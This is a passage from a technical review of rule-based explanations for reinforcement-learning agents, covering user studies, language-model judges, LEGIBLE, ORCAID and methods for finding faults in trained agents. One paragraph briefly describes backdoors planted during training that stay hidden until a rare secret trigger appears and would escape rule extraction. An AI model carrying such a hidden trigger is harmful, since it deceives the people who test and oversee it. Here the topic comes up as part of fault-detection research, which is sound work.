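Boggess and colleagues ran the most informative test of explanations that answer particular questions. Their relevance filter, described earlier, removes robots and predicates that a person considers unrelated to the question. In the test, 116 adults each answered twelve questions about search-and-rescue robots, six with filtered explanations and six with unfiltered ones. Typically, they saw a map and an explanation and had to say whether a certain robot rescues the victim shown.

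People got 5.2 of 6 questions right with the filtered explanations and 2.3 of 6 with the unfiltered ones. The lower score is about what guessing would give. In the published examples, the "when" and "why not" questions have two possible answers and the "what" questions have five, so guessing would average about 2.4. The significance test seems to treat all 1,392 answers as independent, even though each person gave twelve. A difference this large would probably remain significant under a stricter test.

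The filter made the explanations shorter and also improved their content, so the result doesn't show that shorter explanations are easier to understand. The unfiltered explanations often left out the fact that two robots have to cooperate, so someone could read them carefully and still give the wrong answer. Separating these effects would require giving one group long explanations that include the cooperation.

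The same people also compared two summaries of a whole mission: a chart of which robots completed which tasks in which order, and an animation of the robots at work. They answered an average of 1.8 of 2 questions correctly with the chart and 0.9 with the animation, but rated the two similarly. The chart was clearly ahead only on completeness, and the animation scored at least as well on reliability, trust and how well people felt they understood the robots.

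### Full explanations and selected ones

None of these studies gave one group a complete rule set and another group a selection from the same rules. Chen and colleagues made the closest comparison, between full and selective descriptions of a robot's route. They recruited 100 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and showed them three maps, each with a route and seven kinds of explanation. The full description lists every move, while the selective one lists only the moves at critical squares, with a note that all other decisions lead to equivalent routes. In the published example, this reduces the list from seven moves to four.

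People finished the selective description faster, but they gave it lower ratings for understanding and trust. When asked to choose, 57.7 per cent preferred the full description and 26.3 per cent the selective one. People responded better when a reason was added to a single move. The reason "because it leads to the shortest route" raised both ratings, while "because it leads to the most flexible future route" raised the rating for understanding but hardly affected trust.

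An explanation that combined selection with both reasons saved time compared with the full description. Chen and colleagues had expected it to raise self-rated understanding, but it did not. Their abstract is more positive than this result. Participants didn't have to predict a move or answer a question about the route, so the study can't show whether those who read the selective description understood less or only felt less informed.

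Mishra and colleagues compared PolicyExplainer, which draws the conditions for an action as a diagram, with text explanations generated by Hayes and Shah's method. Ten computer science students, none of them experts in reinforcement learning, studied nine explanations in each format. All of these were about the taxi game. The students reported when they thought they had understood, which took the following average times:

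| Question | PolicyExplainer | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Why? | 39.7 s | 97.8 s |
| Why not? | 58.5 s | 86.9 s |
| When? | 56.2 s | 55.8 s |

The times for the text explanations are unreliable because the students gave up on several of them. Their ratings were clearer. On a seven-point scale, all ten students rated PolicyExplainer 6 or 7 for ease of understanding, and none rated the text above 5. PolicyExplainer also got much higher ratings for trust and mental effort. But the study didn't check whether the students understood the explanations correctly.

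The comparison also changed both the format and the amount of information. For a "when" question, PolicyExplainer shows only three rules in a diagram, while the text gives every condition. The students may have preferred the diagram, the selection of rules or both. Several complained that the text was too long, which suggests that the selection played a part.

The timed comparison did not include the stacking and HIV tasks, but the students explored all three tasks for ten minutes using only PolicyExplainer. They all found the stacking robot the most interesting because it carries only one box at a time, and they said the explanations helped them understand this behavior. Three researchers who study HIV and vaccines tried both systems in guided sessions, mainly on the treatment task. They found PolicyExplainer easier to use, and one suggested showing confidence values instead of Q-values.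 These comments are useful for interface design, but they don't show that a doctor would notice a bad treatment recommendation.

The survey of 40 people in *Rule-Bottleneck Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also measured only preference. Participants compared explanations from two agents based on language models, one of which chooses a rule before it acts. The agents assigned wearable devices to people or decided when to issue heat alerts. For both tasks, participants preferred the explanations from the agent that uses rules.

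### Language models as judges

Tests with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers ask language models to judge explanations instead. In the same study, GPT-4o preferred the rule-using agent's explanations in all but one case, which the paper describes as strong agreement with the human participants. But a judge that always chose the rule-using agent, without reading the explanations, would also have agreed with the majority. A better test would check whether the judge and the people agree on the cases where the other agent's explanation is better.

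*ORCAID* relies more heavily on such judges. Six language models compared its rules with decision trees and with Cubist's rules on nine control tasks. For each pair, they answered fifteen questions on a scale from 1 to 5 and then picked a winner. The questions included whether the regions match physical behaviour, how easily a person could trace a failure, and whether the number of parameters is justified.

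On seven of the nine tasks, all six judges preferred ORCAID's rules to the trees. Average scores on those tasks ranged from 3.1 to 4.5 for the rules and from 1.6 to 2.8 for the trees. On the other two, Hopper and Half Cheetah, the judges split evenly and the trees scored slightly higher. Every judge preferred ORCAID to Cubist on eight tasks, and the vote was tied on Hopper.

There are several reasons to discount these scores:

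- Some of the questions directly reward having few regions and few parameters, so the scores partly repeat the size comparison.
- ORCAID's rules were always "Model A", so any tendency to favour the first option would have helped them.
- The scores seem to depend on the opponent. ORCAID's rules for Half Cheetah averaged 2.6 next to a tree and 3.5 next to Cubist.
- No judge had to use the rules to work out an action.

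The last point matters most. The paper's interpretation of a rule for the simulated swimmer conflicts with the printed formula (see the section on continuous measurements). A judge that rates how sensible a rule looks could easily miss such an error.

*Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning* (Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) compared such judges with human experts. Language models wrote short explanations of single actions by agents that balance a pole or land a spacecraft. The experts scored each explanation from 0 to 2 for *soundness*, which means that it describes the action's effects correctly and connects them to the agent's goal. They also scored whether it mentions the features that most influenced the decision, according to a separate calculation. For example, "the left engine helps stabilize the lander" gets 1 for soundness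 because it is true but doesn't explain how.

Three language models then scored 198 explanations for the landing task, with the final score decided by majority vote. The final soundness scores matched the experts' 76 per cent of the time. However, 148 of the experts' scores were 2, so a judge that always answered 2 would have matched them 75 per cent of the time. Weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.63 for soundness and 0.61 for the features. The abstract gives a higher value, 0.77.

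| Experts' soundness score | Explanations | Judges agreed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (wrong) | 38 | 66% |
| 1 (vague or incomplete) | 12 | 8% |
| 2 (correct) | 148 | 84% |

The judges passed 18 per cent of the wrong explanations as fully correct. When Belouadah and colleagues added more explanations with deliberate errors, the judges caught 76 of 95 wrong ones, so they can find many clear mistakes. They had more trouble with vague explanations, often giving full marks to a fluent text that got one effect right and skipped the others. They also rejected some correct explanations because of their wording, for instance treating "assists rightward movement" as contradicting "increases rightward movement".

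These judges, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, are far behind current models, which would probably make fewer such mistakes. Their instructions also included the effects of each action and the influence of each feature. With this information, a language model can be a useful first check for false statements, and the judges ranked the explanation-writing systems in much the same order as the experts did. ORCAID's judges had descriptions of the tasks but no such information about the trained agents' decisions.

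Even if a judge always agreed with experts, that would not be evidence that ordinary readers understand an explanation. A more direct test is to give a language model the rules and a state and ask it for the action. If it answers incorrectly, the rules may be ambiguous, for example because the order of the lines isn't clear. But a correct answer is weak evidence that a person could do the same, because the AI model described in the first section could work out the action from the raw weights of small networks, which hardly anyone would call readable.

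### Trust without understanding

A common objection to short explanations is that they can make people trust an agent without helping them understand it. In Boggess and colleagues' study, people trusted the robots about as much with the animation as with the chart but understood much less, which is some evidence for this. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) found a similar gap with models that classify text and tables of data. It tested whether five kinds of explanation helped people predict a model's output, and people's ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones would help them. Only two clearly helped. LIME, which approximates a model around a single case, helped with tables, and a prototype-based method helped people predict how a changed input would affect the output.

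Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail study is the clearest evidence of misplaced trust. Most students trusted the system when shown an explanation that left out race and gender. Other students saw the actual rules, and their answers provide a standard for how much trust the system deserved, which an ordinary trust survey lacks.

But trust and understanding can rise together. People rated Boggess and colleagues' filtered explanations higher on all seven measures, including trust, and answered more than twice as many comprehension questions correctly with them.

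Short explanations don't always gain more trust. In Chen and colleagues' study, people trusted the selective description less than the full one. The researchers suggest that a longer explanation seems better supported even when it isn't. If so, a long list of rules can create false confidence as easily as a short answer, because it looks complete.

A test therefore needs cases in which the explanation is wrong, as well as questions about how much people trust the agent. For the delivery robot, one group could read the exact list and another the simpler one, which ignores the parcel. Both groups would then say what the robot does when it has a low battery and a parcel, and how sure they are. Readers of the simpler list should get this wrong. If they are as confident as the other group, their trust doesn't reflect how well they understand the robot. The experimenters could then tell them that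 the list is right in 92 of 100 steps, but only 12 of 20 when the battery is low, and see whether their confidence falls.

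## Can the rules expose faults in a trained agent?

Developers can check an agent's rules for mistakes much as they review code. A rule may lack a condition it needs. For example, the delivery robot's rule "forward if not O and C" has no condition about the battery, so a careful reader could notice that the robot ignores a low battery when it has a parcel. The rules may also reveal that the agent relies on a feature irrelevant to the task, or makes the right decision in one situation but not in an equivalent one.

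### A missing condition and an irrelevant feature

In *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues give an example of a missing condition. They trained agents to play Pac-Man, where the player eats pellets in a maze and avoids ghosts. Eating a capsule makes the ghosts "scared" for a while, and the player can then eat them too. Agents trained with the PPO algorithm often ran into ghosts that weren't scared. The rules for these agents referred to ghosts nearly as often as the rules for agents trained with another algorithm, DQN, but much less often to whether the ghosts were scared. In the smallest level the shares were 21 per cent for PPO and 60 per cent for DQN, and in the largest they were 5 and 13 per cent.

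The researchers had already noticed the recklessness by watching the agents play, so the rules helped explain a known fault. The shares alone would not have revealed it, because the DQN agents' share in the largest level is lower than the PPO agents' share in the smallest.

Rules revealed a previously unknown fault in an agent trained to play the video game Pong. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues used VIPER to extract a decision tree from the agent. In the decision they inspected, the tree based the move on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This works because the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball, so the correlation between that paddle's height and the ball's is above 0.99.

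The researchers then made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. Scores fell to the level of random play, both for this agent and for ordinary networks that learn from pixels. Maps of the screen areas that influenced those networks had looked sensible, highlighting the ball and both paddles. After the researchers removed the opponent from the agent's inputs and retrained it, the agent could play with or without a visible opponent.

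### How LEGIBLE learns its rules

LEGIBLE, the main method in the paper by Tappler and colleagues, looks for good decisions that an agent fails to repeat in equivalent situations. It learns rules from the agent, extends them to those situations, and makes the agent follow them.

The rules come from 600 recorded episodes and a learner called RIPPER, which builds one rule at a time. It starts with an empty body and keeps adding the condition with the highest gain:

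gain = p × (log₂(p/t) − log₂(P/T))

Without the new condition, the rule covers T steps, and the agent takes the rule's action in P of them. With the condition, the rule covers t steps, and the agent takes that action in p of them.

The delivery robot charges in 12 of 100 steps. Adding "B" to an empty rule for charging leaves 20 steps, including all 12 charging steps, so the gain is 12 × (log₂ 0.6 − log₂ 0.12) = 27.9. Adding "not C" instead leaves 67 steps and gains only 6.9. RIPPER therefore adds "B" first and then "not C", after which the rule matches exactly the 12 charging steps.

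LEGIBLE multiplies each gain by the feature's importance. It estimates importance with LIME, which makes small changes to a state, records the agent's action after each change, and fits a simple model to the results. Suppose the delivery robot has the light from an earlier example, which is on whenever the robot carries a parcel. "Light off" and "no parcel" then have the same gain. If changing the light never changes the robot's action, the light's importance should be close to zero, so the learner picks the parcel feature. However, LEGIBLE adds up importance over many states, so a feature that matters only in rare situations gets little weight.

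RIPPER runs twice for each action, once to produce *positive rules*, which describe when the agent takes the action, and once to produce *negative rules*, which describe when it avoids the action, such as "don't go north if there is a wall to the north". The examples for a negative rule are states in which the action has the lowest Q-value, and the counterexamples are steps in which the agent took it.

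An action with the lowest Q-value isn't necessarily a bad one. When the delivery robot in the earlier example had a low battery and a clear path, turning had the lowest Q-value, but only by 0.1. A negative rule against turning would look like a firm prohibition, even though turning is almost as good as going forward.

LEGIBLE discards rules that are right less than 90 per cent of the time or apply in less than 1 per cent of steps. It would discard "Turn if O", which is right in 22 of 26 steps (about 85 per cent).

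### From one wall to four

Software testers often don't know a program's correct output, but they can still check how two outputs relate. For example, a program's answer for the factorial of 6 should be six times its answer for the factorial of 5. This is a *metamorphic relation*, and Tappler and colleagues apply the idea to agents. A person writes down which features and actions correspond when a situation changes in a known way.

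In Pac-Man, the relation is a quarter turn of the action and of the directions of walls, food, capsules and ghosts, so north becomes east. The rule "Don't go north if there is a wall to the north" therefore gives three more rules, for east, south and west. In the driving tasks, a rule about one nearby car extends to the other cars, and a rule for changing to the left lane extends to the right.

A program then checks each group of rules while the agent plays. If the positive rules that apply agree on one action, the agent must take it. Otherwise, the program blocks any actions that negative rules forbid, and the agent takes the remaining action with the highest Q-value. Suppose there is a wall to the east and the agent's Q-values are 50 for east and 48 for south. The agent goes south with the rules in place, instead of walking into the wall, staying where it is and losing a point.

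LEGIBLE compares the average return with and without each group of rules, over 250 episodes in Pac-Man and 100 in the driving tasks. If a group of rules increases the return by a statistically significant amount, LEGIBLE counts this as a weakness in the agent.

### Results in Pac-Man and driving

The experiments covered six Pac-Man levels and five driving tasks, with five DQN agents in each. For comparison, the researchers tested random rules with similar lengths and feature values but no symmetry. They tested each group of rules separately, then combined the helpful ones, keeping an addition only if it raised the return. The first two columns of figures show the percentage of rule groups that revealed a weakness, and the last three show average returns.

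| Task | LEGIBLE | Random rules | Agent alone | With combined rules | Agent trained twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, small | 13 | 1 | 1,024 | 1,269 | 1,018 |
| small, no capsules | 11 | 3 | 451 | 636 | 448 |
| medium | 8 | 4 | 1,340 | 1,601 | 1,371 |
| medium, no capsules | 9 | 0 | 841 | 1,050 | 789 |
| original size | 16 | 0 | 1,591 | 2,014 | 1,552 |
| original size, no capsules | 14 | 3 | 785 | 1,195 | 796 |
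| Highway | 5 | 14 | 41.7 | 110.4 | 68.9 |
| Highway-fast | 12 | 20 | 48.1 | 193.8 | 74.3 |
| Merging | 16 | 24 | 23.8 | 28.7 | 25.6 |
| Intersection | 12 | 0 | 11.5 | 12.7 | 11.7 |
| Roundabout | 11 | 6 | 361 | 777 | 499 |

LEGIBLE's rules revealed a weakness in 5 to 16 per cent of tests. The paper's text gives 5 to 24 per cent, but the 24 per cent figure is for the random rules for merging. The combined rules raised returns by 20 to 52 per cent in Pac-Man. In the driving tasks, the increase ranged from 10 per cent at the intersection to a quadrupling on highway-fast. Doubling the training time made little difference in Pac-Man and helped less than the rules in every driving task.

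### Why a gain points to a failure to generalise

The original rule comes from the agent's behaviour, so the agent has already learned it in at least one form. If the agent also followed the turned versions, imposing them would change nothing. A higher return therefore suggests that the agent sometimes breaks one of them and loses reward by doing so.

One rule that revealed a weakness was "don't go north if there is a wall to the north and the nearest food is not to the north". The food condition is redundant, because the direction to the food already takes walls into account. In the original-size level, LEGIBLE's rule for west had four conditions, including that the nearest food was to the south. For some directions, the agents had apparently learned to avoid walls only in narrower circumstances.

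This interpretation is much more convincing for Pac-Man than for driving. Random rules rarely helped in Pac-Man, so the symmetry must have contributed something. In three of the five driving tasks, random rules helped more often than LEGIBLE's. These agents may have been so weak that many arbitrary changes improved them, in which case a gain is weak evidence that symmetry helped.

Each group also includes the original rule, which the agent may break in up to 10 per cent of cases. Some of any improvement could therefore come from enforcing that rule more strictly. Testing the original rule alone would show how much.

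LEGIBLE can find only failures that a known relation connects to something the agent does well. It misses a mistake that the agent makes equally in all four directions, because the rotated rules repeat the mistake. It would also miss the delivery robot's habit of driving on with a low battery, since no symmetry links carrying a parcel to not carrying one. A wrong relation can also hide a fault. For instance, if the reward favours the right-hand lane, changing to the left isn't equivalent to changing to the right, and imposing the extended rule could lower the return.

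### Mirrored rules for continuous actions

*ORCAID* adapts this test to agents whose actions are numbers. It flips the sign of a measurement's weight in a rule's condition and leaves the formula for the action unchanged. The gains were smaller than LEGIBLE's. In the main comparison, the best were 4.2 per cent for Swimmer and 2.9 per cent for Half Cheetah, and there were none for Reacher. The paper concludes that ORCAID's rules generally find weaknesses more consistently than other surrogates do, but on Half Cheetah, decision trees found them in 19 per cent of cases and ORCAID in 14 per cent.

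It is also doubtful that these gains reveal missed symmetries. ORCAID's measurements run from 0 to 1, so mirroring one means replacing x with 1 − x, which changes the threshold as well as the sign of the weight. The method as printed changes only the sign. In the Swimmer example, if every other measurement is 0.5, the original condition holds when the second joint's angle is above 0.57. Its mirror image should hold when the angle is below 0.43, but the printed version never holds. A gain from such a rule still shows that the agent can do better, but not that it failed to learn a symmetry.

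### Describing behaviour and describing computation

Extracted rules describe what an agent does, not how its network computes its actions. The delivery robot's network could produce the same eight actions by checking conditions like those in the rules, by storing a separate answer for each state, or by estimating how long each route would take.

An experiment by Delfosse and colleagues illustrates the difference. They removed calculated relations, such as the distance between two objects, from their agents' inputs but kept the objects' positions. The neural networks did noticeably worse in only one of nine games, because a network can work out relations from positions. The decision trees did worse in six. So a tree that tests the distance between two paddles doesn't show whether the network it imitates calculates that distance internally or combines the positions in some other way.

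If the rules matched the agent on every possible input, this gap would hardly matter for finding faults in its behaviour, but it would still matter for repairing them, because two networks with the same policy can respond differently to further training. Finding out how a network computes its choice requires experiments on its internal parts, such as erasing memory channels in the Sokoban network from the first section.

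### Changing one feature at a time

In practice, rules match the agent only on a sample, where an irrelevant feature can stand in for a relevant one. Changing the features separately can tell them apart. Take the rule "charge if the battery is low and the light is off". With a low battery and no obstacle, the delivery robot would act as follows:

| Parcel | Light | Action | Appears in the record |
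|---|---|---|---|
| no | off | charge | yes |
| yes | on | forward | yes |
| no | on | charge | no |
| yes | off | forward | no |

The first two rows fit a rule about the light and a rule about the parcel equally well, but the last two show that only the parcel matters.

Testing a single state isn't enough to show which features influence the policy. When the robot has an obstacle ahead, a parcel and a charged battery, it switches to charging only if both the battery and the parcel change. A tester who changed one feature at a time from that state would wrongly conclude that neither affects what the robot does.

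Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, argue that altering the environment is the only way to explicitly expose shortcuts in opaque agents. They created more than 224 variations of Atari games, most easier than the originals. In one, the cars on a road have stopped, so the player can simply cross. Every kind of agent they tested, including those that use objects and relations, scored significantly lower on the variations overall.

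If an agent scores lower on an easier version of a game, added difficulty can't be the cause, but unfamiliarity with the new screen may be. A test in Pong reduces this problem by keeping the opponent visible but stopping its movement after it returns the ball. This breaks the link between the opponent's paddle and the ball while leaving the rest of the game familiar. Rules help by suggesting which link to break.

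If the rules are the policy itself, reading them can be enough to predict a failure. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent that learned its policy directly as a decision tree, in a grid where the goal and the lava stayed in the same places during training. The tree already showed that the agent had not learned to find the goal elsewhere, and the agent got stuck when the researchers moved the goal or the lava.

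### Faults too rare to appear

If a fault occurs only in a situation that comes up once in 100,000 steps, a record of 10,000 steps has about a 10 per cent chance of containing it. If the situation comes up once in 1,000 steps, the record will contain about ten examples, but LEGIBLE's minimum of 1 per cent removes any rule that covers only those. A Boolean rule learner with a high penalty on length may also drop the exception.

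An attacker can interfere with training to plant a *backdoor*, a fault that stays hidden because the agent behaves normally until it meets a secret trigger. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024) studies triggers that look like ordinary parts of the environment but depend on conditions that almost never arise naturally. Rules extracted from recordings of normal operation would almost certainly miss these backdoors.

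Finding such faults requires an active search. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) treats the search as a planning problem, in which a program tries sequences of an adversary's actions to find ones that make the agent fail, for example by making a simulated humanoid fall over. Rules can then summarise what a search finds. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) collects faulty episodes and trains a decision tree to predict which episodes go wrong. The rules were highly accurate on CartPole and Mountain Car, but their conditions refer to groups of states with matching Q-values, which are harder to interpret than a condition such as "the battery is low".

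### Planting a fault on purpose

The weaknesses that LEGIBLE found were not planted, so nobody knows how many others it missed. A more direct test is to build a known fault into an agent and see whether people can find it using the rules.

Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) review earlier studies of this kind in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*. In one, people used visual summaries of Frogger agents with deliberate deficits to identify what each agent could and couldn't do. In another, researchers hid the position of the player's ship from a Space Invaders agent. The share of non-experts who identified the flaw rose from 57 to 90 per cent after they saw altered game states that would have changed the agent's action. Neither study used rules. Hayes and Shah did report that their policy descriptions help non-experts diagnose faults, but none of the studies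 in the review compares several methods on the same planted faults.

Rachum and colleagues propose a benchmark, EvalXRL, that would do this, with decision-tree extraction among the candidate methods. An AI coding agent receives a faulty agent, its source code and one explanation method, and tries to repair the fault. The score is

score = (repaired performance − faulty performance) / (healthy performance − faulty performance)

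limited to between 0 and 1. If a healthy agent earns 100, the faulty one 40 and the repaired one 85, the score is 0.75. If the coding agent reaches 70 without any explanation, it scores 0.5, so the method gets credit for only 0.25. As of August 2026 the benchmark was a design without results.

The researchers expect some explanations to make repairs worse by drawing attention to a real symptom instead of the cause. This could happen with rules in one of their test environments, a grid with large treasures worth 10 and small ones worth 1. One planted fault makes both treasures count the same during training. Another sets the discount factor to 0.3 instead of 0.99. Suppose the agent can collect only one treasure, and a small one is one step away and a large one three steps away. With the second fault, the large treasure is worth only 0.3² × 10 = 0.9, less than the small one's 1, so both faults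 lead the agent to take the small one.

A rule that describes this choice would be correct for both agents, but a developer who concluded from it that the rewards were wrong would waste effort on the second agent, whose fault is its low discount factor. The two agents would choose differently if the large treasure were only two steps away. The agent with the low discount factor would go for it, because it would then be worth 3 to that agent, while the other agent would still take the small one.
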